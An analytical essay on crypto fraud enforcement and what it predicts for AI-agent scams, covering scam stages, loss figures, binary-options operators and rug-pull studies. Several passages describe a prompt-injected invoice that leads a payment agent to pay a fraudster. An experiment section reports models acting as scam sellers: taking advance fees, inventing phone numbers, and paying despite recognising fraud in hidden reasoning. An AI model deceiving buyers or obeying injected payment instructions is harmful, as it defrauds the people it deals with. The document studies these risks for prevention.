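# What enforcement against crypto fraud predicts about policing AI-agent scams

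## Crypto fraud, AI-agent scams and who polices them

Crypto fraud covers two overlapping kinds of scheme, those in which the victim pays in cryptocurrency and those in which a crypto investment is the bait. Investment scams account for most of the losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles public complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts reported losses to crypto investment fraud at $7.2 billion for 2025, more than any other source of loss.

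No single body polices this crime. In the United States the FBI and the Secret Service investigate it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues people who sell investments unlawfully, and the Treasury imposes sanctions. In Britain the City of London Police leads the national police response. Many of the culprits are beyond the reach of all these agencies. The UK's National Assessment Centre (2026) describes the fraud threat as typically overseas, online and dependent on technology. Much of the daily work therefore falls to private firms that can refuse a customer, close an account or stop a payment. A chokepoint is a service that many scams depend on, so one rule there can affect them all.

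These arrangements developed to deal with human fraudsters and human victims, and software can now take the place of either. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as messaging, browsing or payments. An AI-agent scam is a fraud in which an agent deceives the victim, is deceived into paying, or is a product that the fraudster describes falsely.

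### One investment scam, stage by stage

Miller (2025), in *Secret Service in U.S. expands a global push against crypto scams*, recounts a typical case that began with a message from a stranger. Scammers also find people through social media, dating apps and advertisements, and they can buy lists of phone numbers and ready-made social media profiles. The phone network, dating app or social platform could intervene at this point. An advertising platform could also require proof of the advertiser's identity before running any ads, a check called advertiser verification.

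According to the FBI, scammers quickly move a friendly exchange from the place of first contact to a messaging app. In romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, they build a friendship or romance over weeks before mentioning an investment. Many of the people writing the messages work in scam compounds, which are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, that hold trafficked workers. The messaging company can close accounts, but it may be unable to read messages on an encrypted service. Police in the host country can raid the compounds if they are willing.

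The stranger then sent the victim to an investment site with charts and customer support, where the first two deposits each appeared to earn a modest profit. The victim sent more and borrowed to keep up, until the platform stopped responding. In the FBI's description of the scam, the site also demands "taxes" and fees when victims try to withdraw, and the scammers vanish with those as well. More firms can intervene at this payment stage than at any other. The company that registered the site's web address can withdraw it. The victim's bank, the exchange where the victim buys the coins, or the operator of a crypto cash machine can question the transfer or hold it. US authorities are pursuing one case involving a fake trading site run from a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand. According to an analysis republished by Asia Times, the victims' money passed through American exchanges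 before it reached the scammers, so regulated companies held it while the fraud was still under way.

In the last stage, the scammers launder the coins by passing them through a string of wallets, pooling them with other victims' money, and changing them into another token or into cash. They do this partly on ordinary exchanges, which in many countries must establish who their customers are (a know-your-customer check), and partly through underground networks. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in crypto from scams and other crimes in 2025. Scammers find these launderers, along with sellers of data and software, on guarantee marketplaces, which are networks of chat groups whose operator holds the merchants' deposits. Exchanges can freeze accounts at this stage, and governments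 can sanction the launderers.

Scammers may target victims again after taking their money. The FBI received 10,516 complaints in 2025 about recovery scams, in which someone posing as a law firm or an official offers to get the lost money back for a fee.

### Why crypto suits fraud, and why it leaves a record

A cryptocurrency transfer needs no bank. The sender's wallet, essentially a secret key, signs an instruction to move coins from one address to another, and a network of computers records it on a shared ledger, the blockchain. Ordinarily, nobody can cancel a recorded transfer the way a card company can cancel a disputed charge. The money arrives within minutes, in any country, at an address that need not carry a name. Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that these payments appeal to scammers, as they do to legitimate users, because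 they cross borders and are instantaneous.

The same ledger is permanent and open to anyone. In *Crypto scams can leave a trail. Don't wait to report them*, McCall (2026) draws on a career at the FBI to argue that a criminal who takes crypto often leaves more evidence than one who takes cash. Someone who sells a fake concert ticket for cash can walk away, but if the buyer paid in crypto, investigators at least know where the payment went. Koven adds that one payment to a scam, once identified, can lead to hundreds of other victims' payments and sometimes to the compound itself. Koven works for Chainalysis, which sells this kind of tracing to governments and companies and so benefits from the claim, but police practice supports it. In the case Miller describes, Secret Service analysts started from the fake site's registration records, found the crypto payment for its web address, and followed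 it to another wallet. They also captured an internet address when the scammer's connection was briefly not disguised.

Stolen crypto is easier to trace than to recover. McCall concedes that a traced wallet may not reveal its owner and that tracing guarantees no refund. The Secret Service's investigations unit seized nearly $400 million in digital assets over about a decade, while Americans reported $9.3 billion in crypto losses for 2024 alone. Recovery is most likely with stablecoins, tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, because some issuers can freeze them. One of the largest recoveries, $225 million linked to romance-baiting, was in USDT, Tether's stablecoin. Issuers with this power can stop a scammer from keeping a supposedly irreversible payment, but only if they freeze the tokens before the scammer swaps them for something else.

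### The three kinds of AI-agent scam

In the first kind, the agent is the scammer. Software could take the place of the friendly stranger in Miller's case, writing to several hundred people, remembering what each has told it, keeping up the friendship for a month and sending each of them a link to the fake site. Part of this is already routine. According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each looking different to its target, though people still direct the work. Researchers have begun to test how well models can deceive people on their own. A scam run this way may leave police with no room full of workers to find.

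Fraudsters can also deceive the agent itself. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical tiny business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent pays the fraudster without the owner clicking on or approving anything. British law offers refunds for payments the customer did not authorise and, separately, for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the customer into sending money. Neither rule clearly fits this case, because the business did authorise the agent to pay and the fraudster tricked only the software.

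The invoice example is hypothetical, but milder versions have happened. After the British shoe shop Russell & Bromley lost its website in 2026, fraudsters put up copies, and in June a scam-checking service found ChatGPT listing some of them in answers to shoppers. CBS News gave American shoppers a similar warning before Black Friday in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026). Revell's *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026) reports that a coalition of global banks fears shopping agents will outpace consumer protection. In the Russell & Bromley case, a person still had to decide whether to pay, but an agent with a card can pay without that check.

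In the third kind of scam, the fraudster sells the agent itself. For example, a company might sell subscriptions to an agent that it promises will trade crypto around the clock at a steady profit. The agent may not exist, with the customer's screen showing invented gains, or it may exist and lose money. In both cases the crime is the company's false description of the agent, and the AI need not deceive anyone. Of the three kinds, this is the closest to what regulators already handle, because a false promise about an investment is the same offence whatever the product is called.

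### How much money

Chainalysis attributes blockchain addresses to particular scams and adds up what they received, which came to at least $14 billion worldwide for 2025. Its first count for a year is always too low because it keeps identifying addresses after the year has ended. Its figure for 2024 later rose from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. Its annual estimates have grown by 24% on average between reports, so it projects more than $17 billion for 2025. A heading in Koven's testimony gives the $17 billion as the sum "stolen", though about $3 billion of it is a forecast. Neither the $14 billion nor the $17 billion includes money that victims handed over by bank transfer or in cash, or crypto sent to wallets that nobody has yet connected to a scam.

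The FBI, which counts complaints, received 181,565 involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $11.4 billion, 22% more than the year before. Its staff remove duplicates where they can, but the crypto label covers any complaint that refers to virtual currency, and the count leaves out people who never complain. Complainants in the United States account for most of the FBI's total. Set against Chainalysis's count, that would mean Americans bear some four-fifths of the world's crypto scam losses, which is unlikely. Either Chainalysis misses a great deal or the FBI's label covers too much, and probably both.

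The Consumer Federation of America has tried to include losses that victims never reported. Its estimate, summarised in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is that online scams and crimes in the United States took $148.2 billion in 2025, of which $80.7 billion involved crypto. Both figures, and the federation's $6.3 billion for fraud using AI, are about seven times what the FBI recorded. The federation seems to have applied one multiplier throughout, which assumes that victims of every type of fraud are equally likely to report it. Its crypto figure is also almost five times what Chainalysis projects for the entire world.

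Figures on AI are weaker still. The FBI first labelled complaints that mention AI in its 2025 data, which include 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, out of $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams. The bureau thinks the gap suggests that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, but there would also be a gap if most of those scams used no AI. Different parts of the report give different counts of complaints that mention both AI and crypto, 7,623 and 8,712.

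In Britain, RUSI quotes a 370% rise in fraud reports that name AI as an enabler, from the 2025–26 assessment by Report Fraud, the national reporting service. The City of London Police, announcing the same assessment, put the rise at 395%, from 193 reports to 956, with losses up from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Both rises start from a very small base. Investment fraud alone cost British victims £879.8 million in the calendar year 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). The count depends on victims noticing and mentioning AI, and the reporting service changed in December 2025, partway through the period. Neither the British label nor the American one separates agents from cloned voices or faked celebrity videos, so neither measures AI-agent scams. Chainalysis finds that scams with traceable purchases of AI tools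 earn more than others, but this may mean only that richer gangs buy the tools.

### Four questions, and the problem of displacement

To judge a measure against fraud, it helps to ask what it targeted (a person, website, account or payment), what changed afterwards and by whose count, where the fraud went, and whether that target still exists when an AI agent does the work. A raid targets a building and the people inside it. An agent needs neither, but it still needs an account to send messages from and a wallet to receive the money.

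Where the fraud went matters because a measure that blocks fraud may only displace it to another country, platform, supplier or label. When the messaging app Telegram removed accounts belonging to the guarantee marketplace Huione, Koven testified, the merchants went on advertising on other platforms, their business "largely uninterrupted". A count of closed accounts would therefore have made the removal look far more effective than a count of the merchants' sales. Displacement can be partial, though, and a measure still does some good if the merchants lose customers or a few weeks' trade by moving.

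Measuring how well an enforcement measure worked requires a comparison group of similar victims, platforms or countries that it did not affect over the same period. Authorities seldom leave one, so past enforcement against crypto fraud is an imperfect guide to policing AI-agent scams. The FBI credits Operation Level Up, its effort against crypto investment scams, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, but that figure depends on a judgement about how much victims would otherwise have sent. Reported crypto losses still rose 22% in 2025, and there is no comparison group to show whether they would have risen faster without the operation.

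Simple before-and-after comparisons can also make a rule look more effective than it was. Chainalysis's first count for any year runs low, and the company later revises it upwards. A rule that took effect last year will therefore tend to look as if it worked, because last year's first count is being compared with revised counts for earlier years.

One of Chainalysis's findings comes closer to a proper test. After removing the long-term trend and seasonal swings from its daily data, it found that pig-butchering receipts drop during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, which is good evidence that many of the scammers work in East and Southeast Asia. The holiday's date is set long in advance and does not depend on what the scammers do. The effects of enforcement are rarely so easy to isolate. Koven links Huione's troubles to Telegram's removals in one passage and to a US Treasury order cutting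 Huione off from American banks in another, and the wallet data alone cannot separate the two effects.

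## Fraud that moved from binary options to crypto to AI trading bots

Investigators often describe online investment fraud as one industry that changes its product as fashions change. *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, describes a wave of telephone fraud, centred on Israel, that moved from binary options to foreign exchange and then to cryptocurrency. Many of the newest brands promise an AI trading bot. If the same people are behind all these frauds, police already have files on many of those who will run AI-agent scams. But the people, their suppliers and their sales script can each carry over from one fraud to the next without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Israel is a good place to look for that evidence because its parliament outlawed the binary options trade on a known date.

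### Israel's ban on binary options

A binary option is a bet that pays a fixed sum if the buyer correctly guesses whether the price of a share, currency or commodity will rise or fall within a set time. Israeli firms sold these bets online and by phone to people worldwide, and many of the firms cheated. *At least 12 under criminal investigation for binary options, forex fraud*, a June 2017 article by Weinglass in The Times of Israel, describes rigged trading platforms, salespeople using false names and refusals to pay out. It estimates that the industry had $5 billion to $10 billion in annual revenue, well over 100 companies, and from 5,000 to many tens of thousands of employees. These ranges are too wide to be a good baseline for judging the ban's effect.

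The Israel Securities Authority stopped investment firms from offering binary options to Israelis in 2016, but they could still sell to foreigners. On 23 October 2017, parliament voted 51 to 0 to ban those sales too. Offenders would face up to two years in prison, according to Calcalist's *Israeli Parliament Bans Booming Binary Options Industry*. Firms had about three months to comply, according to Woliner's *Israel's Binary Options Ban* (2017).

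The regulator had wanted a broader law. The trade news site LeapRate reported that the original wording would have required an Israeli broker to hold a licence in every country where it took clients. This would have covered brokers in foreign exchange (forex) and in contracts for difference (CFDs), which pay or charge the customer according to how far a price moves. Lobbyists, some backed by the companies that supplied binary options platforms, got this requirement removed. Critics immediately warned that firms could slightly alter the product and keep operating.

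Some firms barely had to change because they already sold both forex and binary options. Utrade was an Israeli forex company that the regulator closed in 2015. Its court-appointed receiver reported that the owner also ran several binary options brands, that employees worked across them, and that the group operated as one company. Weinglass found that several firms had shut before the vote and that many had moved their call centres abroad, including to Ukraine. The ban covered only binary options sold from Israel, so a firm could avoid it by selling a different product or moving abroad.

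Binary options schemes continued even after the product was banned. Finance Magnates' *International Scamming Network* describes a group that ran fake investment platforms, including binary options, between 2019 and 2021. The group had its headquarters in Israel and call centres in Romania and Bulgaria, and it took an estimated €89 million from at least 33,000 victims. In September 2026 the Israeli regulator sent prosecutors a new binary options case, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Управление ценных бумаг передало в госпрокуратуру дело о незаконной торговле бинарными опционами* (2026). The case concerns suspected attempts, partly on social media, to get Israelis to trade on Pocket Option, a platform without the required licence.

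### Operators who came back under other brands

American prosecutors, meanwhile, pursued individuals. In September 2017 the FBI arrested Lee Elbaz, chief executive of the binary options company Yukom, on arrival in New York. A Maryland judge later sentenced Elbaz to 22 years in prison and ordered Elbaz to repay $28 million, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Binary options boss exposed by Bureau jailed for 22 years* (2019). Prosecutors indicted 21 colleagues, including Yukom's two owners. The Bureau expected most of the bigger players who had enabled the industry to escape consequences.

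Gal Barak's case can show whether people moved on to other products, unlike the Yukom case, which concerns binary options alone. In September 2020 a court in Vienna sentenced Barak, an Israeli who ran fraudulent brokers from Sofia, to four years in prison. FinTelegram's *Israeli scammer Gal Barak sentenced to 4-year-prison-term*, from a website that campaigns against such brokers, lists brands including OptionStars, XTraderFX and CryptoPoint, with call centres in five countries. FinTelegram's *Vienna Cybercrime Trials* reports takings of more than €200 million from over 30,000 customers. Barak claims to be only a fall guy, as Kurtz (2021) reported in *The Forex Fraud*.

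The US Department of Justice's indictment in *United States v. Kristijan Krstic et al* documents a similar change of product by a group working from China, Serbia and elsewhere. Prosecutors allege that the defendants helped create and market more than 20 fraudulent platforms. Some have names like Options Giants and Instant Options, while others, such as BTC Mining Factory and Dragon Mining, offered shares in cryptocurrency mining.

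The link to binary options is weaker in one of the largest later cases. In January 2023 police raided four call centres in Belgrade that sold fake forex and crypto investments. *Behind the scam* (Peigné, Dragojlo and McNamara, 2025) reports German authorities' estimate that the scheme targeted more than 70,000 people and took €250 million. Serbian prosecutors have indicted 21 people and describe a hierarchy of Israeli managers, senior Serbian staff and local callers. An industry that had moved abroad might well have this structure, but the managers' nationality does not prove that they had worked in binary options, and the local callers were probably new to the business.

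There is therefore solid evidence that a few operators ran one fraud after another, but whether the rest did is unknown. The known cases probably also overstate how common repeat offenders are, because someone who runs ten brands over five years leaves more victims and records than someone who runs one for a month. Together, the Barak, Belgrade and 2019–2021 networks took roughly €540 million over several years, a fraction of what binary options supposedly earned in a single year. Either the old estimate was too high, the industry shrank, or prosecutors have reached only a small part of it.

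### The firms that supply the victims

Most of these call centres bought their victims from affiliates, marketers who earn a commission for each customer they deliver. Lundstrom and Harper traced this trade in *Tell of Spring*. An affiliate places advertisements that lead to a fake news article, often with a celebrity's name and a real newspaper's design. A reader who wants to invest fills in a form with a phone number. The form sends these details to an affiliate network, a broker between affiliates and call centres. The network hides the call centre's identity, and its software tracks what the reader does next so that everyone gets paid.

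In March and April 2024 the researchers found one affiliate's campaign sending readers' details to three networks, TrafficON, Supreme Media and ROI Collective. They connect TrafficON, through a shared address and staff, to a company with an affiliate brand called BoaElite. SpotOption, which launched BoaElite in 2013, supplied the trading platform that hundreds of binary options websites used. But Lundstrom and Harper could not establish what became of BoaElite and found only hints that it continues in TrafficON. Qurium, a Swedish organisation that took part in the research, reports in *Scam Empire* that the companies it had exposed denied the claims and threatened legal action.

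Later evidence of their role in crypto fraud is much stronger. An anonymous source gave Swedish Television 1.9 terabytes of internal files from two call-centre groups that had defrauded more than 32,000 people, and Qurium found all three networks among the groups' suppliers. Qurium (2025) reports that one of the groups, with offices in Israel, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Ukraine, paid affiliates at least $11 million in twelve months and turned 7% of the people who signed up into victims. The two groups also shared some phone, hosting and payment companies, according to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*. The files are better evidence than a shared address because fraudsters had no reason to invent such payments in their own accounts.

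It is well documented that the same suppliers served different crypto brands, but less certain that they had earlier served binary options firms. OCCRP's *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* found that a single operation was behind 81 apparently separate brands. It is just as easy to mistake two groups with no members in common for one gang, since both may buy from the same marketer and use the same payment company.

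Police have begun to pursue the suppliers. In early 2026 a court in Bamberg, Germany, sentenced a central figure in the Milton Group, a call-centre network, to seven and a half years. The defendant ran a call-centre operation in Albania from 2017 to 2019, according to The Record's *German court convicts alleged mastermind behind global investment scam network*. The defendant also distributed software for the fraud, and Apostol (2026), in *German Court Convicts Key Operator of Global Multi-Million Investment Scam Milton Group*, puts the illicit revenue at €42 million. In late 2025 a European operation targeted a crypto fraud and laundering network that had processed more than €700 million, as Riehle reported in *Cryptocurrency Fraud Infrastructure Dismantled*. The operation's second phase targeted the affiliate marketing firms, according to TechRadar's *Europol takes down crypto and laundering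 network worth 700 million*.

In November 2026 police arrested seven people in an investigation coordinated with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Turgeman (2026), in *Three Israelis arrested in Europol's $4.5M investment fraud probe*, reports that a company in Cyprus and Israel is suspected of selling fraud as a service to call centres in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia. German police opened the case in 2022, after a couple could not withdraw money from a trading site. Eurojust's *International coalition uncovers EUR 3 million online investment fraud* describes searches in Belgium and Latvia in September 2022, and in Albania, Cyprus and Israel in May 2025, that appear to belong to the same investigation. Police took more than four years to trace the case from one account to the suspected supplier.

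### The trading bot and the sales call

Automatic trading bots predate the current enthusiasm for AI. Utrade, which opened in 2007, promised customers a "trading robot" that could beat the market. The Israeli regulator alleged that Utrade raised $27 million from 604 people between 2012 and 2015 by deceiving them.

Mirror Trading International made the same promise on a far larger scale and took payment in bitcoin. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, says that Cornelius Johannes Steynberg, a South African, used the scheme to steal more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people over about three years. Customers could join with $100, and the company claimed that its bot traded currencies and guaranteed at least 10% a month, which compounds to more than 200% a year. The company did very little trading. Steynberg created fake customer accounts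 and balances and ran the business as a Ponzi scheme, using some of the newer investors' money to pay older ones.

Steynberg and Utrade both promoted a trading bot, but their sales methods differed. Steynberg's company, Mirror Trading International, grew through websites, social media and bonuses for customers who recruited their friends. Fraudsters with no connection to the binary options industry could copy the idea of an infallible robot from any advertisement.

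Schemes with AI in their names now use the call centres' method almost unchanged. Scamwatch, the Australian government's scam-reporting service, warns about brands including Quantum AI, Immediate Edge and Immediate Connect. People first see a fake news article or an AI-generated imitation of a celebrity (a deepfake) on social media. They leave their details on a website, and a supposed account manager rings to ask for about $250. As on other fake trading sites, the scammers then show victims invented profits and charge them fees to withdraw, although they may first let them take out a small amount.

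A Belgian victim of one Belgrade brand went through almost the same steps in 2020. The victim saw a Facebook advertisement, deposited €250 and began to get daily calls from a "broker". The balance on the screen rose to €3,000 before the account was locked. The first payment requested has barely changed since. Ramsey's *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme* reports that callers asked researchers at the consumer group Which? for £200 to £250 to join Quantum AI. In 2026 Which? found five more deepfake videos for the brand on Facebook and Instagram, which 11,840 accounts had seen.

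This kind of continuity has the best evidence of the three. The two call-centre groups in the Swedish leak used similar scripts and training materials, according to Which?'s *Scam Empire*. The AI brands also have a modest technical link to the affiliate business. Lundstrom and Harper found web addresses beginning with "immediate" on the same server as pages from the campaign they were tracing. But a script is weak evidence of who is using it, because any former employee can take a copy.

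These schemes are also weak evidence of a move into AI. The advertisers use AI to make celebrity videos, and the brand name promises an AI product, but people made the calls to the Which? researchers, some with other calls audible in the background. The SEC's cases over AI-themed investment clubs raise the same question of whether AI helped carry out the fraud or only appeared in the advertising. A count of AI scams by brand name would include many ordinary telephone frauds.

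### Repeat scammers and newcomers in token sales

Blockchains offer a way to work out what share of fraudsters are repeat offenders, which court cases cannot show. In a rug pull, the creator of a new token takes investors' money and abandons the project. *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones* (Huynh, Cervenjak et al., 2024) studied a simple version on two exchanges, Uniswap and PancakeSwap. The creator opens a market by pairing the new token with a valuable coin in a pool. Buyers add more of the valuable coin, and the creator then empties the pool. The study counted only pools that opened and closed within a day, which makes it less likely to have included honest projects that failed. It found nearly 632,000 such pools, linked to about 384,000 scammer addresses.

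One person can control many addresses, so the researchers grouped addresses by operator. They linked two scam addresses if one had sent coins directly to the other or if both had worked on the same pool. Addresses connected by these links, directly or through other addresses, formed a cluster. The researchers excluded exchanges and other public services because these would have linked strangers to one another. This produced 8,467 clusters on Uniswap and 18,042 on PancakeSwap, the largest with 23,399 addresses.

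To check the grouping, they compared the tokens' program code after removing standard components. Tokens in the same cluster were on average 74% similar on Uniswap and 73% on PancakeSwap, compared with 27% and 21% for tokens from different clusters. If every scammer had copied the same public template, the code would also have been similar across clusters, so the gap supports the idea that each cluster has one owner. The method can still wrongly combine two scammers' clusters, since a single payment between them is enough to merge the two.

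The grouping also changes how profitable the scams look. Scammers often use other addresses to buy their own tokens so that the tokens seem popular. One token creator on Uniswap appeared to make 7.25 ether, more than $11,000, in under an hour, but the main buyers belonged to the creator's own cluster and the real profit was about 0.12 ether. Ignoring such purchases inflates estimates of the average profit by at least 32% on Uniswap and 24% on PancakeSwap.

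The same data contain the best evidence that many scammers are newcomers. About 69% of the Uniswap addresses belong to no cluster, and only 4.6% created more than one pool. On PancakeSwap, nearly 20% of addresses created several pools each, and these addresses made 61.2% of the scam pools. Most scammers may therefore be newcomers even where repeat offenders run most of the scams. Some apparent newcomers are probably repeat offenders, because a scammer who funds each new address from an exchange leaves no direct link between the addresses.

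Gafarov (2026), in *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun*, also found a mixture on a site where people launch tokens on the Solana blockchain. Gafarov counted an exit when a token rose sharply and then collapsed while a group linked to its creator did at least half of the selling. Of 679 exits, 307 came from groups with three or more in the same observation window, which lasted between one day and a little over three days. These counts depend heavily on how the groups are defined and how long the window lasts, and Gafarov does not claim that the exits were fraudulent.

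Two other studies examine organised scammers. *From Hype to Collapse* (2026) identifies 78 large groups behind rug pulls on Solana, of which 16 were single scammers reusing one address and 62 were syndicates. In *Understanding Rug Pulls* (2023), Sharma, Agarwal and Shukla sorted 727 abandoned NFT projects into 21 groups (NFTs are tokens that usually represent digital art). They found that one collection had attempted 37 rug pulls in three months. Their cases came from news reports and online accusations, so the sample probably favours scammers who had already attracted attention.

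All of this research tracks people within a single kind of market. It shows that token scammers often run another scam soon after the last, but it does not show that people who once sold binary options now sell tokens. Binary options firms left no public ledger that researchers could compare with the blockchain.

### Who is likely to run AI-agent scams

Existing investment fraudsters are the most likely sellers of AI agents that do not exist or do not work. They have sold imaginary trading robots for well over a decade, and a group that can run 81 brands can add one with "agent" in its name at little cost. Banning a named product would do little to stop them, because they could rename it as easily as binary options firms could switch to forex.

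The same groups have good reason to let agents take over the calls, because employees are expensive and can give evidence against them. One employee in the Belgrade call centre earned an €84,000 commission in one month. Five of Elbaz's staff testified for the prosecution, and an insider's files had helped American investigators to build the case. Kurtz traces the story of Barak's network to a member who rang the German police in 2018 and offered to testify in return for immunity. A gang that replaces its callers with software will have fewer people who can inform on it, so police would have to rely more on seized servers and payment records.

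Agents would also make it easier to start scamming. Affiliate networks already sell victims' phone numbers, and other firms sell the trading platform. Someone with no experience could buy both and leave the conversations to an agent. Evidence from the token markets suggests that cheap tools bring in many one-time scammers and let a few operate on an enormous scale, but it can't reliably predict the ratio between the two groups for AI-agent scams.

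There is less reason to expect the old operators to move into scams that trick an agent into paying, since skill at persuading pensioners by phone does not help much there. Their marketers may be better placed to deceive agents. Lundstrom and Harper found an affiliate that seemed to rely on fake articles ranking highly in Google searches, and a shopping agent that searches the web could come across similar pages.

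Police files on known operators will therefore help with some AI-agent scams but not with those run by newcomers. Targeting suppliers can affect both groups, because both need advertisements, customer details and a way to collect money, whether a person or an agent talks to the victims. But suppliers can also move, as Huione's merchants did, so closing one network may only send its customers to the next.

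## Experiments with AI models as scammers

Established gangs and newcomers would both gain from having an AI agent talk to victims, if the agent can persuade people to pay. Researchers have tested this in simulated marketplace sales, in a week of messages with volunteers and on a simulated social network. They could not take real money from unsuspecting people, so each experiment replaced part of the scam with a substitute, such as an AI buyer or a harmless request.

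### A delivery-fee scam with AI on both sides

The most recent experiment, Squire's *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), uses a small, common fraud in which someone on a site such as Facebook Marketplace offers a free item, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, had ten widely available models play a seller giving away patio furniture. The seller asked for $70 in advance, or for $35 in advance and $35 on delivery if the buyer hesitated. The instructions described the sale in ordinary language, without the word "scam", and Squire used no tricks to get around the models' safeguards.

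The same model also played the buyer, in one of four versions. The credulous buyer needed only to know where to send the money. Another wanted a delivery date and terms that stayed the same, and a cautious one wanted some reassurance, such as paying half on delivery. The guarded buyer did not send money to strangers and would pay only if the seller seemed to be a real person they could find again. Each model held 30 conversations with each version, or 120 per model and 1,200 in all. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them (61%), usually by the third turn.

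| Model | Payments in 120 conversations | Payments by the guarded buyer (30 conversations) | AI cost per payment, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 104 | 15 | 0.1 cents |
| GLM | 102 | 12 | 0.4 cents |
| Kimi | 99 | 19 | 3.8 cents |
| Nemotron | 92 | 3 | 0.3 cents |
| GPT | 90 | 0 | 5.4 cents |
| Qwen | 89 | 1 | 0.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet | 78 | 0 | 2.6 cents |
| Muse | 58 | 0 | 3.4 cents |
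| Claude Opus | 25 | 0 | 13.3 cents |
| Grok | 0 | 0 | – |

Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, refused every time. DeepSeek collected the most payments, and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the only model to persuade the guarded buyer more than half the time. One company's refusal does little good by itself, because a fraudster can switch to another company's model. Several of the most compliant models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and their developers can neither monitor a fraudster's use nor cut it off.

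Refusals account for only some of the buyers who kept their money. Muse, Meta's model, dropped the seller's role in 55 conversations to warn the buyer. Claude Opus usually continued the sale but agreed to take no payment until the furniture arrived, an outcome it reached in 88 conversations. Claude Sonnet and GPT took advance payment from most of the less guarded buyers but agreed to wait until delivery with almost every guarded one. A test that counted only refusals would rate Opus, Sonnet and GPT about equally, although GPT took payment 90 times and Opus 25.

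Muse's warnings sometimes failed because the buyer, also played by Muse, thought they might be prompt injections, which developers train agents to ignore. The buyer reasoned this way in 35 conversations. In four conversations the seller returned to its pitch right after the warning, and three of those buyers paid. A shopping agent with the same training could also disregard an honest fraud warning.

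The guarded buyer paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the task, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three buyers. Sellers that persuaded the guarded buyer mostly did so by making up an identity. Kimi gave it an invented phone number in 16 conversations and DeepSeek did so in eight, and the buyer paid every time. It did so because its instructions named a phone number as sufficient reassurance and it had no way to call the number. A real buyer could have called the numbers, which were all in the fictional 555 range. Still, nobody told the models to invent an identity, and several did so as soon as a buyer asked for one.

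Before each reply, most of the models generate reasoning that the buyer does not see. In 472 conversations, this reasoning or the seller's own messages identified the exchange as a possible scam. The seller refused or warned the buyer in 194 of these, agreed to payment on delivery in 136, and took the money anyway in 133. Sonnet accounts for 65 of the 133, and in one of them its reasoning described the arrangement as legitimate partly because "I do intend to deliver". Squire's explanation is that the models assessed their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk. The true number could be higher, because GPT's reasoning was encrypted, so none of its 90 payments could be counted.

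The instructions never told the models that the furniture did not exist. A model that took payment may have treated the task as helping a genuine, if pushy, seller, so the 61% mainly measures how easily a fraudster can deceive a model with a plausible cover story. This hardly matters to fraudsters, who don't have to tell the model they are running a scam. It matters more to AI companies, because a safeguard that depends on the model recognising fraud will fail whenever the instructions look like ordinary business.

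Because the same model played both seller and buyer, the experiment cannot show whether a high payment rate came from a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Squire does not present the rates as estimates for human buyers. In 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, the seller's reasoning showed suspicion of a test, most often when the seller was Opus or Kimi, so some models may have behaved better than they would in real use.

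### What a conversation costs

Squire paid at most $18.12 for all 1,200 conversations, or about 2.5 cents for each of the 737 payments. That is 0.07% of a $35 fee and 0.035% of a $70 fee. The $18.12 includes the buyer's half of the conversations, which a real scammer would not have to pay for.

Real buyers would pay far less readily than the simulated ones, so it is safer to calculate from the cost per conversation, about 1.5 cents. If the AI were the scammer's only expense, the scam would break even if about one buyer in 2,300 paid $35.

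But a scammer has expenses besides the AI. Squire's simulation did not include a marketplace listing, a seller account that the site might delete, a working payment account or a way to move the money afterwards. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with people from inside scam compounds, reports that scammers often set up social media and dating profiles with identity documents, at $70 to $100. A marketplace account may cost more or less, but at $70 it would cost as much as 4,600 of Squire's conversations. If the site removed the account after two $35 sales, the scammer would only just recover its price.

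A scam that takes $35 at a time used to be worth running at scale only if people would hold the conversations for very low pay. With AI, the scammer's profit depends mostly on how many victims each account reaches before someone closes it.

### A week of messages with volunteers

Romance-baiting takes weeks, whereas marketplace scams can be over in a few messages. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 to find out how much of the work of romance-baiting AI could take over. Of these insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 held more senior or specialised positions, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five victims.

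The insiders described a strict division of labour. Low-level workers make first contact, drop people who have little money or persistent doubts, and build trust with the rest, using scripts and an invented life story. They then hand the victim to senior staff, who introduce the fake investment and extract the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled extraction, management, laundering and technical systems.

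The abstract presents the 87% as a share of scam labour in general, but the staffing data come from that one division. Insiders elsewhere described the same handover, so most compounds probably devote most of their staff to conversation, though nobody has measured the share across the industry. The figure is also the share of workers whose tasks AI might do, rather than the share it has replaced.

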